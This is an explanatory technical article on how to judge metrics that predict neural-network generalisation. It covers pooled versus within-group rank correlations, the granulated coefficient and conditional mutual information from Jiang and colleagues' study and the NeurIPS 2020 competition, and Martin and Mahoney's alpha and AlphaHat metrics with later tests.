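In large grids, an even larger share of pairs differ in many ways. The grid of Jiang and colleagues has three values for each of seven hyperparameters, so each model can be paired with 2,186 others. Two thirds of these (1,458) have a different depth. The same is true of every other hyperparameter, so two models differ in 4.7 of the seven on average. Only 14 of the possible partners, or 0.6%, differ in a single hyperparameter. A pooled tau on this grid therefore contains almost no information about the effect of changing only the learning rate. This is why Jiang and colleagues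 also proposed the granulated coefficient, which uses only pairs that differ in one hyperparameter. Nakai and colleagues also use a version of it because large changes in architecture or hyperparameters can dominate a single correlation over all models.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of pooling. It examines pairs of networks in which one is lower on both a measure of sharpness and a measure of complexity, and counts how often that network still has the larger generalisation gap. With the norm of the weights as the complexity measure, and sharpness measured over fairly large changes to the weights, this happened in 3% to 6% of such pairs in four collections of CIFAR-10 networks, each with a single architecture. The rate rose to 30% when networks of four architectures were pooled.

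A likely reason is that the norm of the weights is not comparable between architectures. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant changes the norm but not the predictions. Cheng and colleagues also tried a norm computed from the network's outputs, which such rescaling cannot affect. With that norm, the rate was between 1.5% and 3.4% for single architectures and 2.1% for the pool. The output norm did much worse on a wide residual network without batch normalisation (a step that standardises the signals between layers), where the rate was 31%.

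The correlation can depend as much on which models a researcher picks from a collection as on which hyperparameters vary. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) found that sharpness and test error rose together overall in a set of fine-tuned networks, but that selecting networks from different pre-training runs could break or reverse the trend.

### Matching the pairs to the choice

A correlation between groups and a correlation within them measure different things, so neither is a corrected version of the other. Tu and colleagues give the example of two kinds of immune cell, CD4 and CD8, counted repeatedly in people with HIV. The correlation between people shows whether those with generally high CD4 counts also have high CD8 counts, while the correlation within people shows whether the two counts rise and fall together over time.

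The pooled tau is useful when the candidates resemble random draws from the grid, as in an automated search over the same depths and learning rates, but most choices involve a different set of pairs of models.

Somebody tuning one architecture needs to compare only pairs of models that share it, so τ_within is the relevant figure. In the example, it correctly ranks metric B higher. Nakai and colleagues' own test of model selection also compares only candidates with the same architecture.

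τ_across includes many comparisons that nobody would make when choosing among architectures. Of the 48 pairs with different depths, only 12 share a learning rate, and some of the others compare a well-tuned network with a badly tuned one. A careful practitioner would tune each depth first and then compare the three best networks. In the grid with the closer depths, these networks have errors of 5.0%, 5.4% and 5.8%, and metric A ranks them correctly. Its tau over these three networks is +1, although on the same grid its pooled tau is −0.45, its τ_across is −0.25 and its τ_within is −1.

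People choosing among finished models to download compare another set of pairs. Their candidates may differ in architecture, training data and training method at once, and the developers have usually tuned them already. A research grid varies a few hyperparameters on one data set and often includes poor values on purpose, to produce a wide range of test errors. Neither the grid's pooled tau nor its τ_within shows how well a metric would rank the downloadable models, so a metric for that purpose needs to be tested on similar published models.

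Researchers can make their results useful for more than one choice by reporting τ_within and τ_across separately. A reader who expects one comparison in ten to be between models of the same depth can then use w = 0.1 instead of the grid's own share. Separate reporting becomes impractical as the number of hyperparameters grows, because two models in a grid with seven hyperparameters can differ in any of 127 combinations of them. It is easier to decide in advance which choice the metric should support and compute tau over the pairs that choice involves.

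## Does holding the other hyperparameters fixed solve the problem?

Holding the other hyperparameters fixed solves only part of the problem. It stops a metric from scoring well just because it reflects network depth. But a metric can still score well by reflecting whichever hyperparameter is left to vary, and the score leaves out every comparison in which two hyperparameters change at once. Jiang and colleagues proposed this method in 2019, along with a second one based on information theory.

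### The 2,187 networks

The study varied depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and the optimiser. Dropout switches off a random share of units during training, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and the optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The networks had 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutional layers, with 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer. The dropout rate was 0, 0.25 or 0.5, and the batch size was 32, 64 or 128. The three optimisers need different learning rates, so momentum SGD used rates from 0.01 to 0.1 and the other two used rates from 0.0001 to 0.001. The learning rate therefore also changes in a slice along the optimiser.

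Jiang and colleagues trained every network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs until its cross-entropy training loss reached 0.01. If they had stopped training after a fixed number of steps, the networks that learn fastest would have fitted the training data more closely, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. The control was imperfect because they estimated the loss from 100 random batches. The final losses therefore varied slightly around 0.01, and even this variation gave the training loss a pooled tau of 0.149. They also left out data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the photographs). Augmented networks often could not reach the target loss, and a metric could have scored well just because its values differed between networks trained with and without augmentation.

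The study computed more than 40 metrics. It repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment five times and trained the same grid once on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, for a total of more than 10,000 networks. Most metrics' scores hardly changed between repeats. The main exception was the variance of the gradients at the end of training. The paper highlights this metric because it correlated positively with the gap along all seven hyperparameters, but its average correlation along dropout over the five repeats was only 0.004.

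### Computing the granulated coefficient

The granulated coefficient, Ψ, takes four steps to compute:

1. Choose one hyperparameter, such as dropout, and fix the other six. This leaves a slice of three networks.
2. Compute tau between the metric and the generalisation gap in that slice.
3. Repeat this for all 729 combinations of the other six hyperparameters, and average the results. This average is ψ for dropout.
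4. Compute ψ for the other hyperparameters in the same way, and average all seven.

In symbols,

ψᵢ = (1/mᵢ) Σ τ(slice) and Ψ = (1/n) Σ ψᵢ,

where mᵢ is the number of slices along hyperparameter i and n is the number of hyperparameters. Slices in which the metric is constant count as zero.

The invented metrics A and B in the previous section both have a Ψ of zero, because each has a ψ of 1 along one hyperparameter and −1 along the other. A practitioner could tell from the two ψ values, but not from their average, which metric to use when choosing each hyperparameter.

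Jiang and colleagues justify Ψ with their hypothetical metric that ranks networks by depth alone. Its pooled tau is 0.362, but its Ψ is only 0.11 because it does no better than chance along the other six hyperparameters. The contrast is sharper on SVHN, where depth has a larger effect on the generalisation gap. Depth alone has a pooled tau of 0.62 there, higher than the 0.57 of the study's best sharpness metric.

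### What the study found

The table compares four metrics on the two data sets.

| Metric | Tau, CIFAR-10 | Ψ, CIFAR-10 | Tau, SVHN | Ψ, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness (magnitude-aware) | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.568 | 0.517 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.563 | 0.294 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 | −0.284 | 0.023 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.616 | −0.329 |

Unlike the basic version, the best-performing sharpness metric changes each weight in proportion to its size. It also searches for the change that worsens the network's performance most. On CIFAR-10, it correlated positively with the generalisation gap whichever hyperparameter was varied while the others were held fixed, though only weakly for dropout.

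The spectral bound, built mainly from the product of the layers' spectral norms, was negatively correlated with the generalisation gap along each of the seven hyperparameters on CIFAR-10. For example, more dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the norms, so the bound predicted a smaller gap for networks with less dropout.

The Fisher–Rao norm weights the parameters by their influence on the network's output. Its Ψ on CIFAR-10 is twice its pooled tau, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that it may capture changes in one hyperparameter but not interactions between several. A simpler explanation may be that the two measures give depth different weights. The norm's ψ is −0.553 along depth and averages 0.27 along the other six hyperparameters. Depth differs in two thirds of the pairs behind the pooled tau but makes up only one seventh of Ψ, so a metric that fails on depth will score higher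 on Ψ than on the pooled tau.

Two versions of the Frobenius norm show how much depth affects both tau and Ψ. The first, the product of the layers' norms, had a pooled tau of −0.297 and a Ψ of 0.117. The second, which is d times the dth root of the product of the squared norms for a network with d layers, had a pooled tau of 0.418 and a Ψ of 0.378. Both versions rank networks of equal depth identically, so all of the improvement comes from comparisons between networks of different depths.

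The ranking of the metrics also depended on when training stopped. With a target loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, Ψ fell to 0.256 for the sharpness metric and rose to 0.345 for the path norm, which put the path norm ahead.

### Two baselines

A Ψ of 0.516 is hard to interpret without knowing what a good score would be. Some hyperparameters barely affect the gap, so even an excellent metric would often misorder networks that differ only in one of those. Jiang and colleagues therefore built a "noisy oracle", which ranks the networks by their true gap plus random noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the oracle had a pooled tau of 0.714 and a Ψ of 0.487. Ψ is lower because networks in the same slice tend to have similar gaps, so the noise can easily reverse their order. The sharpness metric had a higher Ψ than this oracle but a much lower pooled tau.

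A small validation set would produce noise of 2 points. If a network's error rate is 20%, an estimate from 400 held-out photographs has a standard error of that size. The validation set would rank the networks somewhat better than the oracle, because all the networks would be tested on the same photographs and so share some of the sampling error. The best of more than 40 metrics was therefore about as good as a few hundred labelled examples at comparing networks that differ in one hyperparameter, and worse at comparing networks from anywhere in the grid.

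The other baseline is the value of the hyperparameter itself. Practitioners expect a smaller gap from more dropout, a higher learning rate, more weight decay, smaller batches and deeper or wider networks. Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks in each slice by these expectations, without looking at the trained weights.

| Hyperparameter | Its own value | Sharpness metric | Oracle, 2 points of noise |
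|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.969 | 0.148 | 0.657 |
| Depth | 0.909 | 0.824 | 0.717 |
| Weight decay | 0.735 | 0.741 | 0.388 |
| Learning rate | 0.733 | 0.762 | 0.536 |
| Batch size | 0.652 | 0.570 | 0.380 |
| Width | 0.171 | 0.269 | 0.360 |
| Optimiser | −0.055 | 0.297 | 0.374 |

When only dropout varies, the rule "more dropout is better" orders 98% of pairs correctly, compared with 57% for the sharpness metric. The sharpness metric is clearly better only for width and the optimiser, where practitioners' expectations help little.

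Suppose somebody adds the seven rules together, giving a network one point for each step in the recommended direction. In any slice only one of the rules makes a difference, so the sum has the coefficients in the table's second column and a Ψ of 0.59. This is higher than the Ψ of every metric in the study, although the sum needs no trained network at all. (The paper's appendix prints the batch-size coefficient with a minus sign, apparently because it ranks the batch sizes in the opposite direction.)

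Fixing six hyperparameters leaves the seventh as a possible common cause of the metric and the gap. A high ψ along dropout would therefore not show that a metric captures anything about the network beyond its dropout rate. Comparing networks that differ only in their random seed would remove all seven common causes. In the contest announcement, Jiang and colleagues say that a good metric should also be able to rank such networks. But the networks' gaps may differ very little, so this test would need precise measurements of test error.

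### The granulated coefficient in later studies

In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) reported both coefficients for 324 CIFAR-10 networks. They proposed a metric called prunability, the smallest share of its weights a network can keep, with the rest set to zero, without its training loss rising by more than 10%. Networks that need a smaller share should generalise better.

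| Metric | Pooled tau | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised margins | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Sum of training losses | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Prunability | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Robustness to random changes of the weights | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Frobenius norm | −0.61 | −0.11 |

Prunability's ψ is 0.70 along dropout, 0.23 along depth, 0.16 along width and about zero along weight decay and data augmentation, so much of its pooled tau probably comes from dropout. Kuhn and colleagues argue that prunability predicts generalisation better than a closely related metric, robustness to random changes. Prunability leads by 0.22 in pooled tau but by only 0.02 in Ψ.

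The Frobenius norm in this table is the version with the dth root, which had a Ψ of 0.378 in the 2019 study. Here its Ψ is negative, mainly because its ψ along dropout is −0.80. Ψ, like the pooled tau, therefore depends on the grid as well as the metric.

Researchers have continued to use Ψ. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, computed metrics from the path that a network's weights take late in training. One metric treats the weights at each step as a point, joins all the points with the shortest possible set of links, and adds up the lengths of the links, each raised to a chosen power. The new metrics scored higher on the average granulated coefficient than older ones based on the path's fractal dimension, in tests on image transformers and graph networks. The value of each hyperparameter is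 a useful baseline in such comparisons, because it shows how much of the score can be achieved without a metric.

### Conditional mutual information

The second repair in the 2019 study asks whether a metric still provides information about the gap once the values of some hyperparameters are known. For each pair of networks, let V_μ record which one has the higher metric and V_g which one has the larger gap. Choose a set S of hyperparameters and sort the pairs into groups by their values. The conditional mutual information is

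I(V_μ; V_g | S) = Σ p(u) Σ p(v_μ, v_g | u) log [ p(v_μ, v_g | u) / ( p(v_μ | u) p(v_g | u) ) ],

where the outer sum runs over the groups u and the inner sum over the four combinations of V_μ and V_g. It measures how far knowing V_μ reduces the uncertainty about V_g. Dividing by that uncertainty, H(V_g | S), gives a value between 0 and 1. The final score is the lowest value for any set S of at most two hyperparameters, including the empty set.

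This removes any association that one or two hyperparameters can fully account for. The metric based only on depth scores zero, because it adds no information once the depths of both networks are known, whereas Ψ gives it 0.11.

The scores are much smaller than taus. If the networks in a group share the values of S and there are no ties, the normalised information in that group depends only on tau:

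1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a), with a = (1 + τ)/2.

A tau of 0.5 gives 0.19 and a tau of 0.2 gives 0.03. But a tau of −0.5 also gives 0.19, since a metric that we know is usually wrong is as informative as one that is usually right.

The spectral bound benefits from this. The version that measures norms from the initial weights had a pooled tau of −0.576 and a Ψ of −0.508, yet its score of 0.056 was slightly higher than the 0.054 of the best sharpness metric. Jiang and colleagues argue that the bound is still informative about generalisation, but someone who used it as the theory recommends would usually pick the worse of two networks.

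The correlation can even change direction from group to group without affecting the result, because the contest's version of the calculation measures the information in each group separately and then averages. Suppose a metric has a tau of 0.5 among shallow networks and −0.5 among deep ones. Its information given depth is 0.19, the same as for a metric with a tau of 0.5 at both depths. A practitioner could use the first metric only after finding out from test results where it is reversed.

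The procedure comes from an algorithm for discovering causal relations, which keeps a link between two variables if no set of other variables makes them independent. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence that the metric may explain generalisation, but this evidence is weak. A metric that added up the levels of dropout, depth and learning rate would usually score above zero, because fixing any two of them leaves the third free to vary. The noisy oracle, which is a noisy copy of the generalisation gap, scored 0.164, three times as high as any real metric, although it cannot cause the gap. Conditioning on all seven hyperparameters would not help, since each group would contain a single network.

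### The 2020 competition

A competition on predicting generalisation at NeurIPS 2020, a large machine-learning conference, used conditional mutual information as its official score. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number meant to be higher for networks with a larger generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues also defined Ψ in the announcement, but only as an approximation that takes less computation, and said they would rank entries solely by conditional mutual information, averaged over tasks.

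*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) reports that the competition used 550 networks in eight tasks, each with its own data set or architecture. Entrants could download the networks for two tasks and test their code on two more through a public leaderboard. The result depended on the other four tasks. Nearly all the networks fitted at least 99% of their training data.

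The score ignores the direction of a correlation, which soon confused an entrant. In *explain the baseline behavior*, a September 2020 post on the competition's forum, charlesmartin14 (2020) reported that the organisers' sharpness baseline scored only 0.005 on one task. Yet when the entrant split that task's networks into six subsets by model number, tau was between 0.49 and 0.82 in every subset. Training accuracy scored 0.081 on the same task, although its tau was negative in five of the six subsets and about zero in the other. An organiser replied that the score ignored direction and that tau was misleading, and gave the example of the metric that depends only on depth.

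The organiser's reply explains the high score for training accuracy but not the low one for sharpness. Sharpness probably scored low because it didn't order the networks well between subsets, although it did within each one. The official score is the lowest value over several choices of S, including fixing nothing, so a metric needs a strong pooled correlation as well as strong correlations within groups. Martin and Mahoney later analysed the competition's networks for this kind of reversal. Despite its score, sharpness would have been a good guide for somebody tuning a network within one of those subsets.

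*Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (Jiang, Natekar and colleagues, 2021) describes the three best entries and their common failures. Mouton explains that the winners combined a measure of how clearly the classes form separate clusters inside the network with the network's accuracy on artificial images, each made by averaging two training images of the same class. The runners-up tested how well each network performed on altered training images, such as flipped or cropped ones.

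Mouton reports that the winners' score fell by 41% and the runners-up's by 76% between the development tasks and the final ones, but these drops depend on which tasks are compared. In Mouton's table, where scores are multiplied by 100 as is usual, the winners averaged 19.9 over all four development tasks and 22.9 on the final tasks, while the runners-up fell from 39.0 to 10.2. A score of 22.9 corresponds to a tau of about 0.55, positive or negative. Methods that alter the training images seem especially prone to such drops, because an alteration that suits one data set may not suit another.

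The competition's networks are still used as a benchmark. The highest development score in Mouton's table, 50.9, belongs to a method that generates an artificial test set with another neural network and measures accuracy on it. Mouton doubts that this counts as a complexity measure, because it does not link generalisation to any property of the network. It may still be very useful for selecting models. Its success confirms that a metric can score well by predicting accurately, whether or not it explains anything.

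### Partial rank correlation

A third repair keeps all the pairs and subtracts the part of the correlation that a hyperparameter can account for. If z is the hyperparameter, m the metric and g the gap, Kendall's partial tau is

τ_mg·z = (τ_mg − τ_mz τ_gz) / √((1 − τ_mz²)(1 − τ_gz²)).

The metric that carries information only about depth has a partial tau of zero given depth, because its correlation with the gap equals its correlation with depth multiplied by the gap's correlation with depth. Unlike conditional mutual information, partial tau also shows whether an association is positive or negative.

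Many networks share the same depth, so the partial tau depends on how the correlations handle ties. For metric A in the previous section, the pooled tau is 0.45 and the tau within every depth is −1. The partial tau given depth is −1 if all three correlations in the formula are tau-b, but −0.16 if they are tau-a. The tau-a value understates how badly the metric does at each depth.

Partial tau also assumes that the hyperparameter has an order and that its effects mostly run in one direction. Optimisers have no natural order, and the best learning rate is often in the middle of the range. Suppose a large grid has three learning rates, and both the metric and the gap are lowest at the middle one but otherwise vary at random. Their pooled tau is about 0.44, all of it due to the learning rate. Neither rises or falls overall with the learning rate, so both correlations with z are zero and partial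 tau is also about 0.44. Computing tau separately at each learning rate would correctly give about zero.

### Trading one hyperparameter against another

Ψ uses the 15,309 pairs that differ in one hyperparameter, which are 0.64% of the 2,390,391 pairs in the grid of 2,187 networks. It tests whether the metric moves in the right direction, but not whether it moves by the right amount. The amount matters when one change improves a network and another makes it worse.

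For example, suppose that a team can use only a certain amount of computation, and that the computation a network needs is proportional to its depth times the square of its width. Halving the depth then reduces computation by as much as dividing the width by √2. Let a be the number of times the team halves the depth, starting from 8 layers, and b the number of times it divides the width by √2, starting from 400 channels. Suppose the gap rises by 3a + b percentage points, so that losing depth does more harm than losing width, while the metric equals a + 3b. Each cell in the table gives the rise in the gap, followed by the metric.

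| | 400 channels (b = 0) | 283 channels (b = 1) | 200 channels (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers (a = 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 6 |
| 4 layers (a = 1) | 3, 1 | 4, 4 | 5, 7 |
| 2 layers (a = 2) | 6, 2 | 7, 5 | 8, 8 |

In every row and every column, the gap and the metric rise together, so tau is 1 in all six slices and Ψ is also 1. Of the 36 pairs in the grid, the metric orders 27 correctly and 9 incorrectly, which gives a pooled tau of 0.5. In all nine misordered pairs, one network is deeper and the other is wider.

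Suppose the budget allows only networks with a + b = 2, the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The three candidates have 2 layers and 400 channels, 4 layers and 283 channels, or 8 layers and 200 channels. Their gaps rise by 6, 4 and 2 points, and their metric values are 2, 4 and 6, so the metric ranks them in exactly the reverse order. A team that trusted the metric because of its perfect Ψ would pick the 2-layer network, whose gap is 4 points larger than the 8-layer network's.

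Conditional mutual information does not reveal the problem either. It is 1, its maximum, given depth or given width, and 0.19 with nothing fixed, so the final score is 0.19, which would have been a respectable result in the competition. Partial tau is 0.52 given depth alone but zero given both depth and width, because this metric is only a combination of the two. The zero correctly shows that the metric adds no information beyond the hyperparameters, but the team cannot tell from it that the metric will select the worst option available.

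The direct test is to compute tau among networks that require equal compute. A grid may contain few of these unless the researcher plans for them, because doubling the width usually adds more compute than doubling the depth. A broader test would use pairs that differ in exactly two hyperparameters. The grid of 2,187 networks has 91,854 such pairs, six times as many as Ψ uses. If moving each hyperparameter in a particular direction usually reduces the gap, then in half of these pairs each network has the better value of one hyperparameter and the worse value of the other.

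## Has the overall trend reversed inside groups of real networks?

The overall trend reversed in one of the two collections of networks that Martin and Mahoney examined after the NeurIPS 2020 competition. That collection contains 54 networks of three depths. At each depth, the more accurate networks tended to have a smaller alpha, but across all three depths they tended to have a larger one. A metric for the size of the weights showed the opposite pattern. Martin and Mahoney concluded that size metrics are suited to comparing architectures, and alpha to tuning a single architecture. The data show the reversal clearly, but provide much weaker support for this general rule.

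The competition called the two collections Task 1 and Task 2. Task 1 has 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and modelled on VGG, an image network with a stack of convolutional layers followed by dense layers. Task 2 has the 54 networks with the reversal, trained on SVHN. These networks follow the Network-in-Network design, which averages the final features over the whole image instead of passing them through large dense layers. According to the contest announcement by Jiang and colleagues, the Task 2 grid combines 6, 9 or 12 convolutional layers with three dropout rates, two weight decay values and three batch sizes.

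### Scale and shape

The log spectral norm measures the scale of a layer's weights. It is the base-10 logarithm of λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the layer's weight matrix multiplied by its own transpose. Martin and Mahoney averaged it over the layers. Generalisation bounds that contain norms suggest that better networks should have smaller values.

Under Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization, alpha, the shape metric, should also be smaller in better networks. When averaging alpha, Martin and Mahoney left out layers where it was 8 or more, which the power law describes poorly.

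The two predictions are hard to reconcile. A smaller alpha usually comes with a larger λ_max, because the tail is heavier. If the eigenvalues followed the power law closely, the network with the smaller alpha would have the larger norm, and only one theory could be right about that network. But the fits are often poor, so the strength of the link varies. Within the groups, the absolute value of tau between the two metrics ranged from 0.03 to 0.91.

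### The reversal in Task 2

The table shows how well each metric orders the Task 2 networks by test accuracy within each group. R² is the share of the variance in accuracy that a straight line accounts for. A positive tau means the correlation is in the predicted direction, so the signs are opposite to those in the paper's appendix.

| Convolutional layers | Networks | Log spectral norm, R² | Log spectral norm, tau | Alpha, R² | Alpha, tau |
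|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 0.21 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 9 (group 9xx) | 6 | 0.17 | −0.47 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 9 (group 10xx) | 12 | 0.32 | −0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 18 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Alpha's trend matches its theory's prediction in every group. The log spectral norm's trend is the opposite of what its theory predicts in three groups, and the norm shows no trend among the networks with 12 layers. When Martin and Mahoney pooled networks of different depths, both trends reversed, so the norm's trend matched its theory's prediction and alpha's was the opposite of what its theory predicts.

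The paper's text describes three groups of 18 networks for Task 2 and four groups of 24 for Task 1, but it lists four groups for Task 2 and six for Task 1. The described groups match the competition's grid, which has three depths for Task 2 and four for Task 1. The listed groups seem to be blocks of model numbers, and the networks with 9 layers probably fall into two blocks because their numbers run past 1,000. The reported taus confirm the group sizes in the table. In group 10xx, for example, the tau between the two metrics has an absolute value of 0.636, or 42/66, which is possible with 12 networks but not with 18. By the same check, three of the Task 1 groups have only 12 networks, and at least one of the others probably mixes two depths.

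Martin and Mahoney show the pooled trends as lines through scatter plots but report no pooled tau, and the averages in their appendix are plain means over the groups. Of the 1,431 pairs in Task 2, 459 share a depth, and alpha's tau over those pairs is roughly 0.54. The pooled tau would be negative only if alpha's tau over pairs of different depth were below about −0.25. The plots suggest a strong effect of depth, but the pooled tau does not necessarily reverse when the trend line does.

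An independent analysis of the same networks supports the role of depth. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) used correlations between neurons' activity instead of weights. It merged neurons into clusters, starting with the most strongly correlated, and recorded the correlation at each merge. The networks separated clearly by depth, and depth strongly influenced the generalisation gap. At a given depth, networks did better if the correlations at which their clusters merged were weaker on average and varied less.

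### How AlphaHat removes the reversal

AlphaHat multiplies alpha by the log spectral norm in each layer and averages the products:

AlphaHat = (1/L) Σ αₗ log₁₀ λ_max,ₗ,

where L is the number of layers. Martin and Mahoney had already used it to rank hundreds of published networks, and they wrote the post-mortem partly to explain why it worked. On Task 2, AlphaHat is lower for better networks both within each depth and overall.

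The invented example below shows how this can happen. Each network has one weight matrix, and accuracy rises from the top row to the bottom.

| Network | Alpha | Log spectral norm | AlphaHat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, badly tuned | 3.0 | 1.40 | 4.20 |
| Shallow, well tuned | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Deep, badly tuned | 4.0 | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| Deep, well tuned | 3.5 | 0.95 | 3.33 |

Better tuning lowers alpha and raises the norm, while more depth raises alpha and lowers the norm. AlphaHat falls in every step because whichever of the two metrics falls always changes by the larger proportion. For example, tuning the shallow network lowers alpha by 17% but raises the norm by only 7%. If tuning had raised the norm by 25%, AlphaHat would have risen to 4.38 and ranked the two shallow networks in the wrong order.

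The cancellation therefore depends on the data, and it fails within the Task 1 groups. AlphaHat has a tau close to zero in five of the six groups and −0.70 in the sixth, where it puts about 85% of pairs in the wrong order.

Another problem with the product is that the logarithm of λ_max is negative when λ_max is below 1, so a smaller alpha then raises AlphaHat instead of lowering it.

Another problem is that multiplying one layer's weights by b and dividing the next layer's by b often leaves the predictions unchanged but can change the metrics. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, argue that this rescaling can give every norm-based metric an arbitrary value, even after averaging over layers, whereas alpha does not change. Their claim about norm-based metrics holds for AlphaHat but not for the average log spectral norm, because the increase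 in one layer's logarithm cancels the decrease in the other's. AlphaHat is therefore less robust to this rescaling than either of the metrics it combines. For example, if the layers have alphas of 3 and 5 and b is 10, the logarithms change by +2 and −2, so their average stays the same but AlphaHat falls by 2.

### A division of labour

Martin and Mahoney expect scale metrics to capture large changes, such as changes in depth or width or the addition of residual connections, and shape metrics to capture finer changes, such as changes in batch size or step size. They suggest this may be because people already use norms to control the capacity of networks, especially when they change the architecture, whereas nobody trains networks to have a small alpha. Alpha instead reflects correlations that training has extracted from the data. They did not test this hypothesis.

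Martin and Hinrichs (2025) give similar advice in *SETOL*, a theoretical account of both metrics. They recommend average alpha for comparing versions of a single model that differ only in regularisation, and AlphaHat for comparing models of different sizes. But they add that alpha also works very well for comparing different transformers, so the division is not strict. They also report that better models tend to have a larger log spectral norm in practice, the opposite of what the bounds suggest. Martin co-wrote both papers, so this is not independent confirmation.

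The post-mortem's own appendix gives reasons for doubt. The table shows each task's mean tau across its groups, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Metric | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log spectral norm | −0.61 (−0.73 to −0.41) | −0.36 (−0.60 to −0.01) |
| Log Frobenius norm | −0.07 (−0.58 to 0.30) | 0.57 (0.05 to 0.87) |
| Alpha | 0.41 (0.10 to 0.55) | 0.63 (0.25 to 0.87) |
| AlphaHat | −0.11 (−0.70 to 0.06) | 0.53 (0.14 to 0.87) |
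| Misfit of the power law | 0.22 (−0.18 to 0.82) | 0.66 (0.25 to 0.87) |

The Frobenius norm is also a scale metric, but it does almost as well as alpha within the Task 2 groups, so the log spectral norm's failure there does not extend to all scale metrics. The misfit, which is the largest gap between the observed eigenvalue distribution and the fitted power law, does slightly better than alpha on Task 2. Part of alpha's success may therefore come from differences in how well a power law fits each network.

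Task 1 does not support using scale metrics to compare architectures either. The log spectral norm rose with accuracy both within the groups and overall, the opposite of what its theory predicts, even though about three quarters of the pairs in Task 1 differ in depth. The Task 1 groups also do not hold the architecture fixed, since each contains some networks with 256 filters in the last convolutional layer and some with 512.

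Alpha's results are more consistent, with a correlation of the predicted sign in all ten groups, but some of the correlations are weak. The tau of 0.25 among the networks with 6 layers could easily be chance, because the standard deviation of tau for 18 independent networks in random order is 0.17.

The trend across depths in Task 2 is based on only three depths. If depth has a large effect on a metric for reasons unrelated to accuracy, the pooled trend has about an even chance of opposing the trend within depths, so one reversal in two tasks is unsurprising. Alpha and the norm reverse in opposite directions, but these reversals are not independent evidence because the two metrics tend to move in opposite directions. Martin and Mahoney also introduced average alpha as a metric after a preliminary analysis of these same networks, and explained AlphaHat's success after seeing the results.

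### Later tests

Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained small networks on MNIST with 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. For each metric, Loftus predicted the accuracy of each combination from a line fitted to the others. R² was 0.167 for alpha, measured in a single layer, and 0.219 for the norm of all the weights. Loftus attributes these low values to the paradox that Martin and Mahoney described, but did not analyse each depth separately, so the experiment shows only that both metrics predict accuracy poorly when all four hyperparameters vary together.

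In another experiment, Loftus kept the architecture and hyperparameters fixed and replaced between 0% and 100% of the training labels with random ones. Alpha had an R² of 0.984, compared with 0.149 for the best norm. This is consistent with alpha working when the architecture is fixed, although the networks differed in label quality rather than hyperparameters.

The most direct challenge to AlphaHat comes from *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), which Mahoney co-wrote. The paper compares the metrics for networks from torchvision, a public library, with the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The older weights cover three families of architecture. The current weights, from May 2026, cover eight and exclude vision transformers and networks that use dropout just before the last layer. The table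 gives Spearman's coefficient over all families together. Positive values again mean that the correlation is in the predicted direction.

| Metric | Older weights | Current weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 0.89 | −0.35 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.88 | −0.54 |
| Alpha | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| AlphaHat | 0.87 | −0.53 |
| Free energy of the last layer | −0.48 | 0.71 |

With the older weights, the norms rank different architectures correctly and alpha does not, which fits the proposed division well. But AlphaHat is no better than the norms alone. With the current weights, the correlations for all four metrics have the wrong sign. The change in the set of architectures cannot fully explain this, because AlphaHat's coefficient among ResNets alone fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have optimised the current weights so heavily that they are over-regularised.

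Wilson and colleagues' own metric, the free energy, depends on the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the last layer's eigenvalues. It works on the current weights but fails on the older ones, where it ranks ResNets and DenseNets well but ranks the VGG networks in reverse. They attribute this to the dropout before VGG's last layer. A new metric can therefore correct one pooled ranking and still fail on another.

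Mason-Williams and colleagues question whether alpha matters to accuracy at all. They trained networks on MNIST while holding the eigenvalues fixed, with alpha in the range 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy. Such networks therefore don't need a small alpha to perform well. But fixing the eigenvalues also lowered accuracy to about 90%, from about 97% with ordinary training, and alpha could still be a useful guide among networks trained in the ordinary way.

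The shape of the weight matrices may partly explain why alpha performs poorly when architecture varies. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, point out that the eigenvalues of a random matrix lie closer together when the matrix is far from square. For a large square matrix with suitably scaled random entries, they range from 0 to 4. For a 512 × 100 matrix, the size of the last layer of a ResNet-18 with 100 classes, they range from about 0.3 to 2.1. The narrower range makes the tail look lighter and raises the estimate of alpha, so a well-trained layer can appear badly trained.

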